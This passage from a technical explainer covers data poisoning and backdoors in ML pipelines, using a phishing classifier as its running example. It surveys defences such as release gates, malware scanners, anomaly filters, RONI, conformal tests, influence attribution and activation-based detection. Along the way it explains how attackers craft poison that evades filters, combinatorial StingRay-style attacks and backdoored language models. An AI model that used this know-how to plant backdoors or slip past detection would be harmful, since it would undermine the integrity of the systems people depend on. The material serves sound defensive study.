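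Such access may be easier to get than it sounds. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that Hawkins and colleagues at IBM X-Force Red have carried out for clients who hired them to test their defences. Credentials turn up on file shares, in public code repositories and in notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code. Training machines often fetch and run new code automatically, so someone who can write to a repository may be able to take control of the machine. In one scenario, the stolen account had read-only access to the machine-learning platform but could write to the storage behind it, which was enough to replace a registered model. Hawkins doesn't describe tampering with a poisoning gate, but many companies will keep their gate settings and test data in the same kinds of repository and storage.

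The defences divide control so that one account, or one person, cannot both produce a model and approve it.

| What needs protecting | Risk | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gate code and thresholds | An engineer loosens or removes a check | A separate team owns them, and a second person reviews every change |
| Held-out dataset | Someone deletes or relabels awkward examples | Training jobs have no access, evaluation jobs can only read, and the gate checks the dataset's hash before each run |
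| Reference model, approved hashes and public keys | The gate compares the new model with the wrong thing | The pipeline's own accounts cannot write to them |
| Gate results | Someone forges a pass or reuses an old one | Each gate signs its results with its own key |

A signed result should include the hashes of the model, the held-out dataset and the release gate's configuration. The gate can then reject a passing result that belongs to another model or came from a loosened threshold. When the company adds recent mail to the held-out dataset, the updated dataset needs its own approval and hash.

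Separate ownership can delay an urgent release until a second reviewer is available, and a very small team may not have one. It also can't stop two people who collude, or an administrator who controls every account. An append-only log held by another organisation would at least preserve evidence of what they changed.

### Malicious code is different from a learned backdoor

Some model files can contain program code as well as the model's parameters. A file in Python's pickle format, for example, can run commands on the computer that loads it. Security companies often call putting malicious code in a model file "model poisoning" too, and Hawkins uses the term this way. A scanner for malicious code looks for these commands, whereas a check for a learned backdoor has to examine how the model responds to inputs or what its parameters encode.

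*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a scanner that loads and runs each model while recording its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a network. ModelShield then compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Half of the scans took 12.3 seconds or less, so a pipeline could easily run one before releasing a model.

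A scan of 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms between late March and early May 2026 found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One was disguised as a language model and opened a remote connection that gave an attacker control of the computer. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Four existing scanners, which inspect files without running them, detected between 29% and 93% of the 41.

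That comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 models are the ones it had found itself. In a subset of 10,000 models, the other scanners together flagged eight that proved malicious on inspection, and ModelShield had caught only five of them. On a separate test set, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 37 of 84 malicious ones. Most of the missed files did nothing harmful while ModelShield was running them. Ali and Case therefore recommend using both types of scanner.

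A phishing classifier with a learned backdoor would pass either type of scanner. It performs the same kinds of calculation whether or not a message contains the trigger, and it opens no suspicious files or connections. ModelShield's "Backdoor / Persistence" category covers programs that alter system files to keep an attacker's access to a computer, not learned backdoors. Scanners can also overlook other parts of a model file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) hid instructions in the template that formats a language model's input, and Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag them.

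A malicious-code scan is still worth running before the accuracy test, because code that runs when the evaluation job loads the model might falsify the score. The company can also avoid most of this risk by converting the model to a format such as SafeTensors, which stores parameters without executable code. A learned backdoor would survive the conversion because it is part of the parameters.

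## Can poisoned examples be caught before training?

Because hashes and signatures can't reveal poison that was in a batch from the start, the pipeline also has to check the examples themselves. Data validation, which engineers developed to catch mistakes, tests whether a batch has the expected form and composition. Anomaly filters score how unusual each example is and discard those with the highest scores.

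### Data validation

Much of current practice comes from Google. In *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation*, Mewald and Polyzotis (2018) announced TFDV, an open-source library for checking training data that arrives continuously and in quantities too large to inspect by hand. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that errors in the input data can cancel out the gains from better algorithms. According to a 2019 blog summary of the same name, hundreds of Google's product teams used the company's validation system to check several petabytes of data a day.

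In the phishing pipeline, data validation could run five tests on each new batch:

- *Schema.* Every record needs a sender, a date, a text and one of the two labels.
- *Value ranges.* A date in the future or a message of 200,000 words suggests a fault. The SpamBayes attack might fail here if the attacker packed too many everyday words into each message.
- *Duplicates.* Comparing hashes finds exact copies. Near-copies need a locality-sensitive hash, which works much like the perceptual hashes used for pictures.
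- *Label balance.* The share of phishing messages should be close to its usual level.
- *Distribution shift.* The mix of languages, attachment types and so on should resemble that of earlier batches.

A simple measure of shift is the largest change in any category's share:

d = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of category i in earlier batches and qᵢ its share in the new one. If PDF attachments rise from 20% to 26% of a client's messages and no other type changes by more, d is 0.06. An attacker who replaces 2% of a batch can raise d by at most 0.02, and a batch of 1,000 messages can easily vary that much by chance.

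TFDV detects drift by comparing successive versions of the training data, and skew by comparing the training data with the data that reaches the live model. For example, a skew test would reveal that the text-cleaning program removes links from training messages but not from live ones.

Data validation can also expose a careless attacker. The ransomware variants on VirusTotal all had the same compile time, so a test of that field's distribution could have flagged them. But if a client relabels only 20 phishing messages, as in the earlier example, the data would probably pass all five tests.

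### Anomaly filters

An attacker who wants to change a model has to add examples that differ in some way from the sound ones, and anomaly filters try to detect that difference. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, define five common filters. Each filter assigns a score s(x, y) to an example with features x and label y. Three of the scores are:

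- *Distance to the class centroid:* s = ‖x − μ_y‖, where μ_y is the average of all examples labelled y.
- *Distance to nearest neighbours:* s = the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the dataset.
- *Training loss:* s = ℓ(θ; x, y), where θ stands for the parameters of a model trained on all the data, and ℓ measures how badly that model fits the label y.

The "slab" filter, a variant of the centroid filter, measures distance only along the line joining the two class centroids. The SVD (singular value decomposition) filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data. It scores each example x by the size of the part of x that those directions leave out.

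All five filters define what is normal from the same data they check, including any poison. To see the effect, suppose the phishing pipeline describes each message by two counts, links and words about payment, and has 100 messages labelled legitimate. The ordinary ones average one link and one payment word, and none has more than four links or five payment words. The attacker adds phishing messages labelled legitimate, each with seven links and nine payment words. The table compares one such message among 99 ordinary ones with five among 95. The neighbour filter uses k = 3 and compares only messages with the same label.

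| Score | Ordinary message (2 links, 1 payment word) | A single mislabelled message | Each of five mislabelled messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | 0.9 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Distance to third-nearest neighbour | 1 or less | at least 5 | 0 |
| Training loss | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

Five mislabelled messages move the centroid only from (1, 1) to (1.3, 1.4), so each is still √(5.7² + 7.6²) = 9.5 away from it. The neighbour filter, however, misses all five. A single mislabelled message is at least √(3² + 4²) = 5 away from any ordinary one, but each of the five has four others with exactly the same counts, at a distance of 0.

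The losses in the table are invented but follow a common formula, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yt), where y is +1 for phishing and −1 for legitimate, and t is the model's output, which is positive for suspected phishing. If the model gives the single message an output of 2, the loss under its false label (y = −1) is 1 + 2 = 3. Fitting five such messages reduces the total loss more than fitting one. If their output falls to −0.4, each has a loss of 0.6.

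The operator also has to choose a cut-off. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the defender discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class. In the phishing pipeline, this rule would remove 1,000 of the 20,000 messages every Sunday, even in weeks without poison. Many of them would be unusual but not poisoned, such as the first invoices from a new supplier, and the classifier may need examples like these.

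### A filter for a continuous malware feed

A company can keep poison out of the filter's standard of normality by training the filter on separate data. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested a filter of this kind on a simulated feed of Windows programs. They divided the data into four parts, each with equal numbers of malicious and benign programs:

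- 40% to train the company's first detection model
- 20% to serve as the incoming feed
- 20% to train the filter
- 20% for the final evaluation

The simulated attacker added pieces of benign programs to malicious ones without changing what the malicious programs do. The pieces were either whole sections of a file or entries in the import table, which lists the library functions a program calls. The attacker had no access to the company's model but could test the altered programs on a substitute model trained on public data.

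The filter consists of three models, which analyze a program's byte distribution, content (such as text strings and library names) and structure. A program enters the training set only if the three models' outputs agree. When the poisoned programs had eight added imports and eight added sections, the filter stopped 95.6% of them and kept 84.5% of the clean programs. At that rate, a company that received 20,000 clean programs would hold back 3,100 of them.

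The structural model alone stopped 94.2% of these programs, compared with 25.0% for the byte model and 18.4% for the content model. In the final evaluation, the byte model misclassified 17.6% of benign programs, compared with 4.8% for the structural model. A filter without the byte model might therefore keep considerably more clean data while letting through little additional poison.

To measure the damage poisoned examples can do, Dolejš and colleagues also trained the detection model on altered programs that the pipeline had wrongly labelled benign. When the pipeline labelled the same programs correctly, the detection model's performance stayed stable.

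| Poison in the training data | Poison share | Recall | False positive rate | ROC AUC | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.947 | 0.032 | 0.9922 | 0.597 |
| 2 added imports | 2.85% | 0.860 | 0.009 | 0.9918 | 0.794 |
| 8 added imports and 8 added sections | 6.73% | 0.931 | 0.020 | 0.9922 | 0.700 |

The most damaging programs had only two added imports, even though they made up less than half as much of the training data as the heavily altered programs. The 95.6% filtering rate applies only to the heavily altered programs. Dolejš and colleagues describe import changes as highly detectable but give no filtering rate for the programs with two added imports, so their headline result doesn't show how well the filter stops the most harmful poison in their experiment.

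The table also shows how a team could overlook the damage. Recall (the share of malicious programs that the model detects) fell, and the model trained on the lightly altered poison misses about 140 of every 1,000 malicious programs, up from 53. The false positive rate (the share of benign programs that the model flags) also fell, from 32 in 1,000 to 9. ROC AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malicious program a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. It fell by only 0.0004 because it depends on the order of the scores, not on the threshold above which the company treats a program as malicious.

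Most of the damage thus seems to come from the higher threshold, which may result from how the company sets it. In the experiment, the company aims for a false positive rate of 0.5%. If it measures that rate on poisoned data, a malicious program mislabeled as benign counts as a false positive whenever it receives a high score. The company then has to raise the threshold to meet its target.

This would also explain why light changes did more damage. Adding two imports changed the substitute model's classification from malicious to benign for only 2.9% of the malicious programs, compared with 50.8% for the heaviest changes. The company's model probably also still classified the lightly altered programs as malicious, so their false labels would have raised the threshold further. Dolejš and colleagues instead suggest that light changes did more damage because lightly altered programs lie closer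 to the model's decision boundary. A company can guard against a shifted threshold by setting the threshold on trusted data and comparing the old and new models at the same false positive rate.

Dolejš and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They used a reduced set of 12,500 programs and poisoned the feed only once, so the experiment can't show what happens when an attacker adds a little poison before each release. The attacker also optimised the changes against the substitute model, not the filter.

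### Poison designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues studied a much better-informed attacker, who designs the poison to pass all five filters they define. The attacker adds poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data. The defender then runs one filter, discards 5% of each class and trains on the rest. An attack succeeds only if it substantially raises the test error whichever filter the defender uses.

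On the Enron dataset of spam and legitimate email, adding only about 124 poisoned messages to 4,137 clean ones raised test error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, error rose from 12% to 29%. The effect was smaller on photographs of dogs and fish, where error rose from 1% to 8%, and negligible on handwritten 1s and 7s.

The attacks succeed partly because poisoned examples can make one another harder to detect, as the five messages did in the small example above. A tight cluster passes the neighbour filter because every point in it has close neighbours. It can also become part of the main pattern that the SVD filter treats as normal. Its training loss is also lower, because a change in the model that fits one point will fit the others too.

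The centroid and slab filters are harder to mislead this way, because 3% of the data can barely move an average. The attacker therefore looks for the most damaging points that these filters allow. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering these points need not weaken the attack on common linear classifiers with two classes. If the filter allows a fixed convex region for each class (one without dents or holes), copies of just two points, one from each class, can change the model in any way that many different points could. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

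The error also rose by far more than the share of poison. If training directly minimised the number of mistakes on the training data, an attacker who controlled a share ε of that data could raise the training error by at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 3.1 percentage points for ε = 3%. But the number of mistakes is hard to minimise, so in practice training minimises a smoother measure such as the hinge loss. A single example's hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few extreme examples can change the model a lot.

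These experiments favour the attacker in several ways. The models are linear, and the attacker knows the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, whereas a client of the phishing company would know only its own batches. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, though the attacks still worked against the other filters. The poisoned messages were lists of word counts that needn't correspond to readable text, so a person might well notice something odd about them. These were also availability attacks, so a test on clean held-out data would easily reveal an error of 24%.

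Koh and colleagues found that the filters did defeat the older attacks they tried, which were not designed to evade filters. They conclude that researchers should test a defence against attackers who know about it and try to evade it. Neither the malware filter nor the conformal test described below has yet passed such a test.

### What can strengthen a filter?

One remedy is to measure distances only to examples the company trusts. Koh and colleagues cite such a neighbour filter by Paudice and colleagues (2018). In the example with links and payment words, each mislabelled message would be at least 5 away from any trusted legitimate message, however many copies the attacker sent. But an unpoisoned message of a new kind may be just as far away. Koh and colleagues leave open whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting too many such examples. A company can also use trusted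 data to measure how an example or batch changes a retrained model, but this takes much more computation.

For some datasets, researchers can prove that filters limit the damage. Steinhardt and colleagues (2017), whose work Koh and colleagues discuss, calculated an upper bound on the test error that any attacker can cause when the defender uses the centroid and slab filters. At low poison rates, the bound guaranteed real protection on the handwritten digits and, to a lesser extent, on the dog and fish photographs, but none on the Enron and IMDB text datasets. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are more vulnerable because they have many more features and a less clear separation between the classes. If so, a filter's success on images is weak evidence that it will work on email.

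Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors will solve the problem. Even when a detector has a perfect model of clean data, an attacker can sometimes distort the averages and other statistics that training relies on. They consider robust estimation more promising, which limits how far a small share of the data can move a result, although its guarantees hold only under assumptions about how the clean data is distributed. Sever, a practical version from Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018), had shown good early results, but Koh and colleagues had not yet tried to break it.

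### A test for poison that works

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, start from the effect of the poison rather than its appearance. They argue that poison cannot work without making a model trained on it measurably different from one trained on clean data. Their Conformal Separability Test looks for this difference in four steps:

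1. Train one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data.
2. Choose an input x. For each possible label y, use each model to calculate a p-value, which is roughly the share of known examples that fit their labels no better than x fits y. A low p-value means that the label is implausible.
3. For each label, take the smaller of the two p-values.
4. Find the largest of these smaller values. If it is no higher than a chosen limit ε, flag the input, because no label is plausible under both models.

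Suppose the input is a phishing message that contains a backdoor's trigger phrase. The clean model gives "phishing" a p-value of 0.60 and "legitimate" 0.01. The suspect model gives them 0.02 and 0.70. The smaller p-value is 0.02 for "phishing" and 0.01 for "legitimate". The test flags the message because the larger of these two, 0.02, is below ε = 0.05. For a phishing message without the trigger, both models would give "phishing" a p-value above ε, and the message would pass.

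If both datasets are sound and independent, the theory limits the probability of a false alarm to 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05. The guarantee of detection is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean model but the only plausible label under the suspect model. The test checks for this same disagreement, so the guarantee follows almost directly from the definition.

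An attack can succeed often without meeting that definition every time. In one experiment, the researchers added a small patch to pictures of traffic signs and changed their labels. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the patch changed the model's answer as intended 88% of the time, but the test missed between 27% and 44% of the patched pictures, depending on ε. At a rate of 1%, the attack almost always worked, and the test missed between 1.4% and 14.3%. At the same rate on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it missed less than 2%. The false alarm rate never exceeded 1.6% on either dataset.

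These poison rates may understate how much poison the models received. Esfandiari and colleagues patched a new random set of pictures in each pass through the training data, whereas a contributor's poisoned examples would stay the same. Over 100 or 200 passes, many more pictures would have carried the patch than the rate for a single pass.

They also tried the test on Witches' Brew, the clean-label method that researchers had used against Google Cloud AutoML. Across 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, the attack succeeded 35% of the time. The test missed 9% of cases and had a false alarm rate of 3%. But Witches' Brew changes the model's answer on one chosen picture, which the attacker doesn't have to put in the training data. To detect the attack by comparing the two models' answers, the company would have to test them on that picture or one very like it.

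The test answers part of Koh and colleagues' objection, because poisoned examples cannot change a model trained only on separate clean data, however well they support one another. The guarantee doesn't cover Koh and colleagues' own attack, though, because it applies to triggers added to existing labelled examples and not to new examples that create a false pattern. This is a serious gap for the phishing company, whose clients send new messages every week. The company would also need data it knows to be clean, and Esfandiari and colleagues don't establish how much. The test also requires a model trained on the suspect data, so the company can use it to keep a poisoned model out of service but not to avoid a trial training run.

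Esfandiari and colleagues did not try the test against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might aim for a weaker backdoor. If the suspect model gave "legitimate" a p-value of 0.50 and "phishing" 0.08, it would still predict the attacker's label. But with ε = 0.05, "phishing" would remain plausible under both models, and the test would pass the message.

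## What does training with and without a batch reveal?

Another way to judge a suspect item is to train a model with and without it and count the mistakes each version makes on other data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this check, which they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), as a defence against the SpamBayes attack described earlier. Like the Conformal Separability Test, RONI tests for the effect of poison rather than its appearance.

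### How RONI scores a message

To test a suspect message Q, RONI goes through five steps:

1. Draw a small training set T and a separate validation set V.
2. Train a filter on T and count its errors on V.
3. Add Q to T, train again and count the errors on the same V.
4. Repeat with new draws of T and V, and average the change.
5. Reject Q if the average rise in errors is above a cut-off.

With n draws, the score is

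impact(Q) = (1/n) Σᵢ [eᵢ(Tᵢ ∪ {Q}) − eᵢ(Tᵢ)]

where eᵢ(S) is the number of errors on Vᵢ after training on S. The following invented figures compare a message stuffed with everyday words with an ordinary spam message.

| Draw | Errors without Q | Errors with the stuffed message | Errors with the ordinary spam message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
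| 5 | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Average | 7.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

The stuffed message has an impact of 7.0 and the ordinary one 0.6. In the fourth draw the ordinary message even seems to help, so a single draw isn't enough. T also has to be small, because one message among 20 can change a filter noticeably, but one among 10,000 seldom will.

### The SpamBayes experiment

Nelson and colleagues used 20 training messages and 50 validation messages, half of them spam, and drew both sets five times. They tested 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 attack messages, 15 from each of seven variants of what they call a dictionary attack. One variant put an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words into each message.

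RONI caught every attack message and raised no false alarms. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so any cut-off between the two would have separated them. The gap is fairly narrow, though, and a cut-off that suits these 225 messages might not suit another week's mail. Even an ordinary spam message could make the filter misclassify more than a sixth of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in V, probably because a filter trained on 20 messages is unstable. Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

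RONI failed against their other attack, the focused attack, which targets one expected message. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid out of a customer's inbox could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. After training on this spam, the filter may mark the bid as spam. When the attacker added 100 such messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and had a 50% chance of guessing each word of the target message, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

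RONI could not tell these attack messages from ordinary spam, because the harm falls on a future message that V doesn't contain. RONI also misses a backdoor, for the same reason, if no validation message contains the trigger.

### Why use trusted validation data?

In the original experiment, T and V came from the same pool of mail that the filter would train on. If 5% of that pool is already poisoned, a 20-message T has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one poisoned message. A filter that has learned from one dictionary message may have little accuracy left to lose, so a second such message will look less harmful than it is. False labels in V are worse, because RONI then counts the attacker's answer as correct.

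The company can avoid both problems by drawing T and V from messages that its own analysts have labelled. Koh and colleagues describe RONI with such a trusted set as the baseline. They point out that trusted data can be expensive or impossible to collect, that clean-label poison might get past the people who vet it, and that a company with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone. RONI therefore suits a company with enough trusted data to judge other people's examples but too little to train a good classifier.

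### Testing whole batches

Testing the phishing company's 20,000 weekly messages one at a time would take 100,000 small trainings, plus the baselines. Testing the 20 batches takes far fewer. Suppose the company has 4,000 trusted messages, separate from the held-out dataset that it uses to test finished models. For each of five draws, it trains a baseline on 2,000 of them and validates on the other 2,000. It then adds each batch in turn to each of the five training sets:

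5 baselines + 20 batches × 5 draws = 105 trainings

If a full run on 20,000 messages takes 30 minutes and training time is proportional to the number of messages, a baseline run takes 3 minutes and each of the other runs takes 4.5. The total is 7 hours 45 minutes on one machine, or about half an hour on twenty. The company can also spread the work over the week by testing each batch when it arrives.

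The rejection rule needs to change, however, because 1,000 new messages usually improve a spam filter even if some of the labels are false, whereas a single message seldom improves it much. Suppose a typical batch lowers the number of validation errors from 100 to 88, an impact of −12, and a batch with 50 false labels lowers it only to 99. The original rule would accept both batches because both reduce errors. The company should instead compare each batch's impact with that of the others and investigate any batch that helps much less.

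That comparison produces false alarms too. If the impacts of honest batches follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 errors, a batch that falls 11 errors short of the average is 2.75 standard deviations below it. A cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations would catch that batch but also flag about 0.6% of honest ones. With 20 clients, there would be at least one false alarm in roughly one week out of eight.

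A more serious problem arises when a client's mail differs from the trusted messages. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) reports a test of RONI in federated learning, where clients train on their own data and send model updates to a server. Ten honest clients and five malicious ones helped train a classifier of handwritten digits. The validation set's 10,000 images were spread evenly over the digits, but the honest clients' data was not. In every round, RONI gave a failing score to every client except the honest one with the digit 1, so it would have rejected nine of the ten honest clients along with the attackers.

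The phishing company's clients differ much less than that, but a hospital's mail doesn't look like a bank's, so the trusted messages should include some from each kind of client. Quarantine is also a better response than automatic rejection, because rejecting the wrong data can make a model worse than leaving the poison in. When *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested RONI on poisoned regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, the mean squared error was 18.11% higher than with no defence.

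### Poison that works only in combination

A classifier's answer changes only when its score crosses a threshold. Suppose a classifier gives a phishing message a score of 2.0, where any positive score means phishing, and each poisoned training message lowers that score by 0.15. One poisoned message lowers it to 1.85. Thirteen lower it to 0.05, and the fourteenth lowers it to −0.10, so the phishing message gets through. Tested individually, each of the 14 poisoned messages changes no answer, so its impact is zero even if the phishing message is in V.

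Testing a batch solves this if all 14 arrive together and the target is in V. An attacker with two client accounts can put seven in each of two batches, and each batch alone then leaves the score at 0.95. The company could test every pair of batches, but 20 batches make 190 pairs, which need 950 trainings plus the baselines. Testing pairs could also miss an attacker who has a third account.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues built an attack called StingRay on this principle in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). To get a malicious Android app past a detector, StingRay takes harmless apps and gives each a few of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it requests. It discards any altered app that would do too much damage by itself, and keeps adding others until the detector misjudges the malicious app.

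They also proposed tRONI, a targeted version of RONI that replaces the validation set with one input that the model is known to have misclassified. It draws small subsets of the training data and keeps those that produce a classifier that labels the input correctly. It then adds a suspect example to each subset, retrains, and rejects the example if the share of classifiers that now misclassify the input exceeds a limit. The limit starts high and falls in stages, so that tRONI removes the most obvious poison first.

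The table gives results against attackers who knew everything about the model. The exploit predictor uses Twitter posts and public databases to estimate which software flaws criminals will exploit, and the breach predictor estimates which organisations will suffer a data breach.

| Classifier | Attacks that succeeded | Undone by RONI | Undone by tRONI | Performance after tRONI, relative to the unpoisoned model |
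|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware detector | 50% | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| Exploit predictor | 6% | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| Breach predictor | 34% | Timed out | 20% | 96% |

RONI's zeros come from a variant without trusted validation data. On the malware detector, they cover only the 97 successful attacks for which that variant finished in time. Trusted data would probably not have helped much, since StingRay limits how much harm it does to anything other than the target. Suciu and colleagues ran neither method on their image classifier, because each would have had to train a model more than 50,000 times for every limit they tried.

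The larger problem is that tRONI requires someone to have already found a misclassified input and to know the right answer. It cannot stop a poisoned model from going live, though it may help find the source after an incident. If the phishing company has kept its 105 small models, a similar search by batch takes almost no computation. The company can run a reported message through all of them and check whether the five models trained with one client's batch let it through while the baselines block it.

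Training on many random combinations of data can expose poison that works only when enough poisoned examples are present together. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) choose a fraction at random, include each data source with that probability, train a model, and record how strongly it gives the wrong answer under investigation. They repeat this many times, then use regression to estimate each source's average effect. In the example above, some of the random subsets will contain 13 of the poisoned messages, and adding the fourteenth to those subsets makes a visible difference.

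The method needs roughly c × k × log₂N trainings, where N is the number of sources, k is the number of poisoned ones, and c is a constant that varied between 8 and 48 in Lin and colleagues' experiments. On handwriting from 3,578 people, ten of whom supplied false labels, about 1,900 trainings found 78.9% of the ten with no false accusations. On a million product reviews from 1,000 sources, 11 of them poisoned, about 2,600 shorter trainings, each starting from the finished model, found 97.3% of the poisoned sources, and 99% of the accusations were correct. By the same formula, finding one dishonest client among 20 would take about 100 trainings, though the review experiments used at least 300 sources. Like tRONI, the poison searches started from a known wrong answer.

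### Can estimates replace retraining?

For a large language model, even one extra training run may cost too much. Data attribution tries to work out from the finished model which training examples contributed to a particular output. The best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates what would happen if the developer removed a training example z and retrained:

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

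Here z′ is the output under investigation. L is the loss on a single example, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. H describes the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move if z were missing. A high score means z made the output more likely.

Even an exact calculation would have much the same weakness as RONI. In one experiment with 50 poisoned images among 50,000, Lin and colleagues could remove up to half of the training data at random without changing the model's wrong answer, so removing any single image had almost no effect. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add in *Under the Influence* that the effect of leaving out one example also varies with the randomness of training, and that the formula assumes a fully trained model, which large models rarely are.

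In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution methods could trace a backdoored model's triggered answers to the poisoned training examples. They fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a mix of ordinary and backdoored instructions. Of the 100 examples that influence functions ranked highest, only three to five were poisoned, about as many as a random draw would contain. LESS, the best of the other gradient methods, found five to ten. But when the poison was openly harmful content, at least nine of the ten examples that LESS ranked highest were poisoned.

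Almost all of the top 100 training examples retrieved by their own method, RepT, were poisoned. RepT compares the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and the change to that state that would make the answer more likely, with the same quantities for each training example. A prompt containing the trigger presumably resembles the training prompts that contain it, which would help explain the result. For a backdoor in images, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) similarly reports that influence methods struggled to retrieve the poisoned 1% of the training set, while a newer method found nearly all of it.

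Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used a model simple enough to calculate influence exactly and still got different rankings depending on whether they measured the loss or the model's raw score for a class. A ranking may therefore be poor because it is based on the wrong quantity, even if that quantity was calculated accurately.

Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. They tested their method on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. Given one insecure and one secure code sample, the method ranked the insecure one as more closely related to the harmful answers 86.5% of the time on a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time on a Qwen model, compared with 50%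 for guessing.

These methods all need a bad output to start from, so they are better suited to investigating an incident than to approving a release. An investigator who has a triggered message might first search the training data for its odd phrases. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which a standard keyword search was better than an influence method at finding the documents that stated a fact. The team can check any list of suspect examples by retraining without them, at least on a smaller model. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) uses such a comparison to test its estimates. It adds one example with a flipped label, predicts the effect, and then retrains fully.

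*GradSentry* (2026) is an anomaly filter that examines each fine-tuning example's gradient instead of its features, and it does not need a bad output. In its experiments, the gradients of backdoored examples were spread more evenly over many directions than those of clean ones, so a filter could remove them before training. An attacker who knows about it could try to craft examples with ordinary-looking gradients, much as Koh and colleagues crafted poison to pass the older filters.

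## Does a poisoned classifier carry detectable traces?

Once the company has trained its phishing classifier, it can run every training message through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers its internal units compute on the way to an answer. A backdoored network has learned to respond strongly to the trigger, even if the trigger is a small part of the input, so poisoned messages that look ordinary in the raw data may stand out in the activations. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are two methods of searching for such messages. Both need the trained model and its whole training set, so they belong among the checks made after training.

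### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a check with five steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the activations aᵢ of the examples with that label and subtract their average ā.
3. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the centred activations vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are aᵢ − ā.
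4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction: sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

Spectral signatures score each example by how far it lies from the average along the main direction of the data, whereas the SVD filter described earlier scores what the main directions leave out. The method uses the main direction because a strong trigger tends to create one. It works if the poisoned examples are a minority of their class and differ from the clean examples by more than the clean examples differ among themselves. The average then stays close to the clean examples, and the poisoned ones lie far from it along that direction. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, removing the poisoned examples and retraining brought the error rate on triggered inputs to within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

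### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from a similar idea. A backdoored network gives ordinary and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. It recognises features of the target class in an ordinary example, but features of the original class plus the trigger in a poisoned one. The last hidden layer's activations for examples with that label should therefore form two groups.

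The check first reduces the activations to a few dimensions, because clustering works poorly in very high-dimensional data. It then applies k-means to each class. This algorithm places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one so as to minimise

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where μ(i) is the centre of the group that contains example i. As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means splits every class in two, whether or not it contains poison. The operator therefore needs a rule for deciding which splits are suspicious. A common one flags the smaller group if it makes up an unusually small share of the class.

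### A toy example

Suppose the network has only two internal units, and ten training messages carry the label "legitimate". Eight are ordinary messages, four with activations (1, 1) and four with (3, 1). The other two are phishing messages that contain the attacker's trigger phrase. Both have activations (2, 6) because the second unit responds strongly to the phrase.

The average is (2, 2). Subtracting it puts the ordinary messages at (−1, −1) or (1, −1) and the poisoned ones at (0, 4). The squared values add up to 8 along the first unit and 40 along the second, so v points along the second. An ordinary message scores (−1)² = 1 and a poisoned one scores 4² = 16. Clustering also separates the two groups. The check flags the smaller group because it makes up 20% of the class, which is below the 35% limit.

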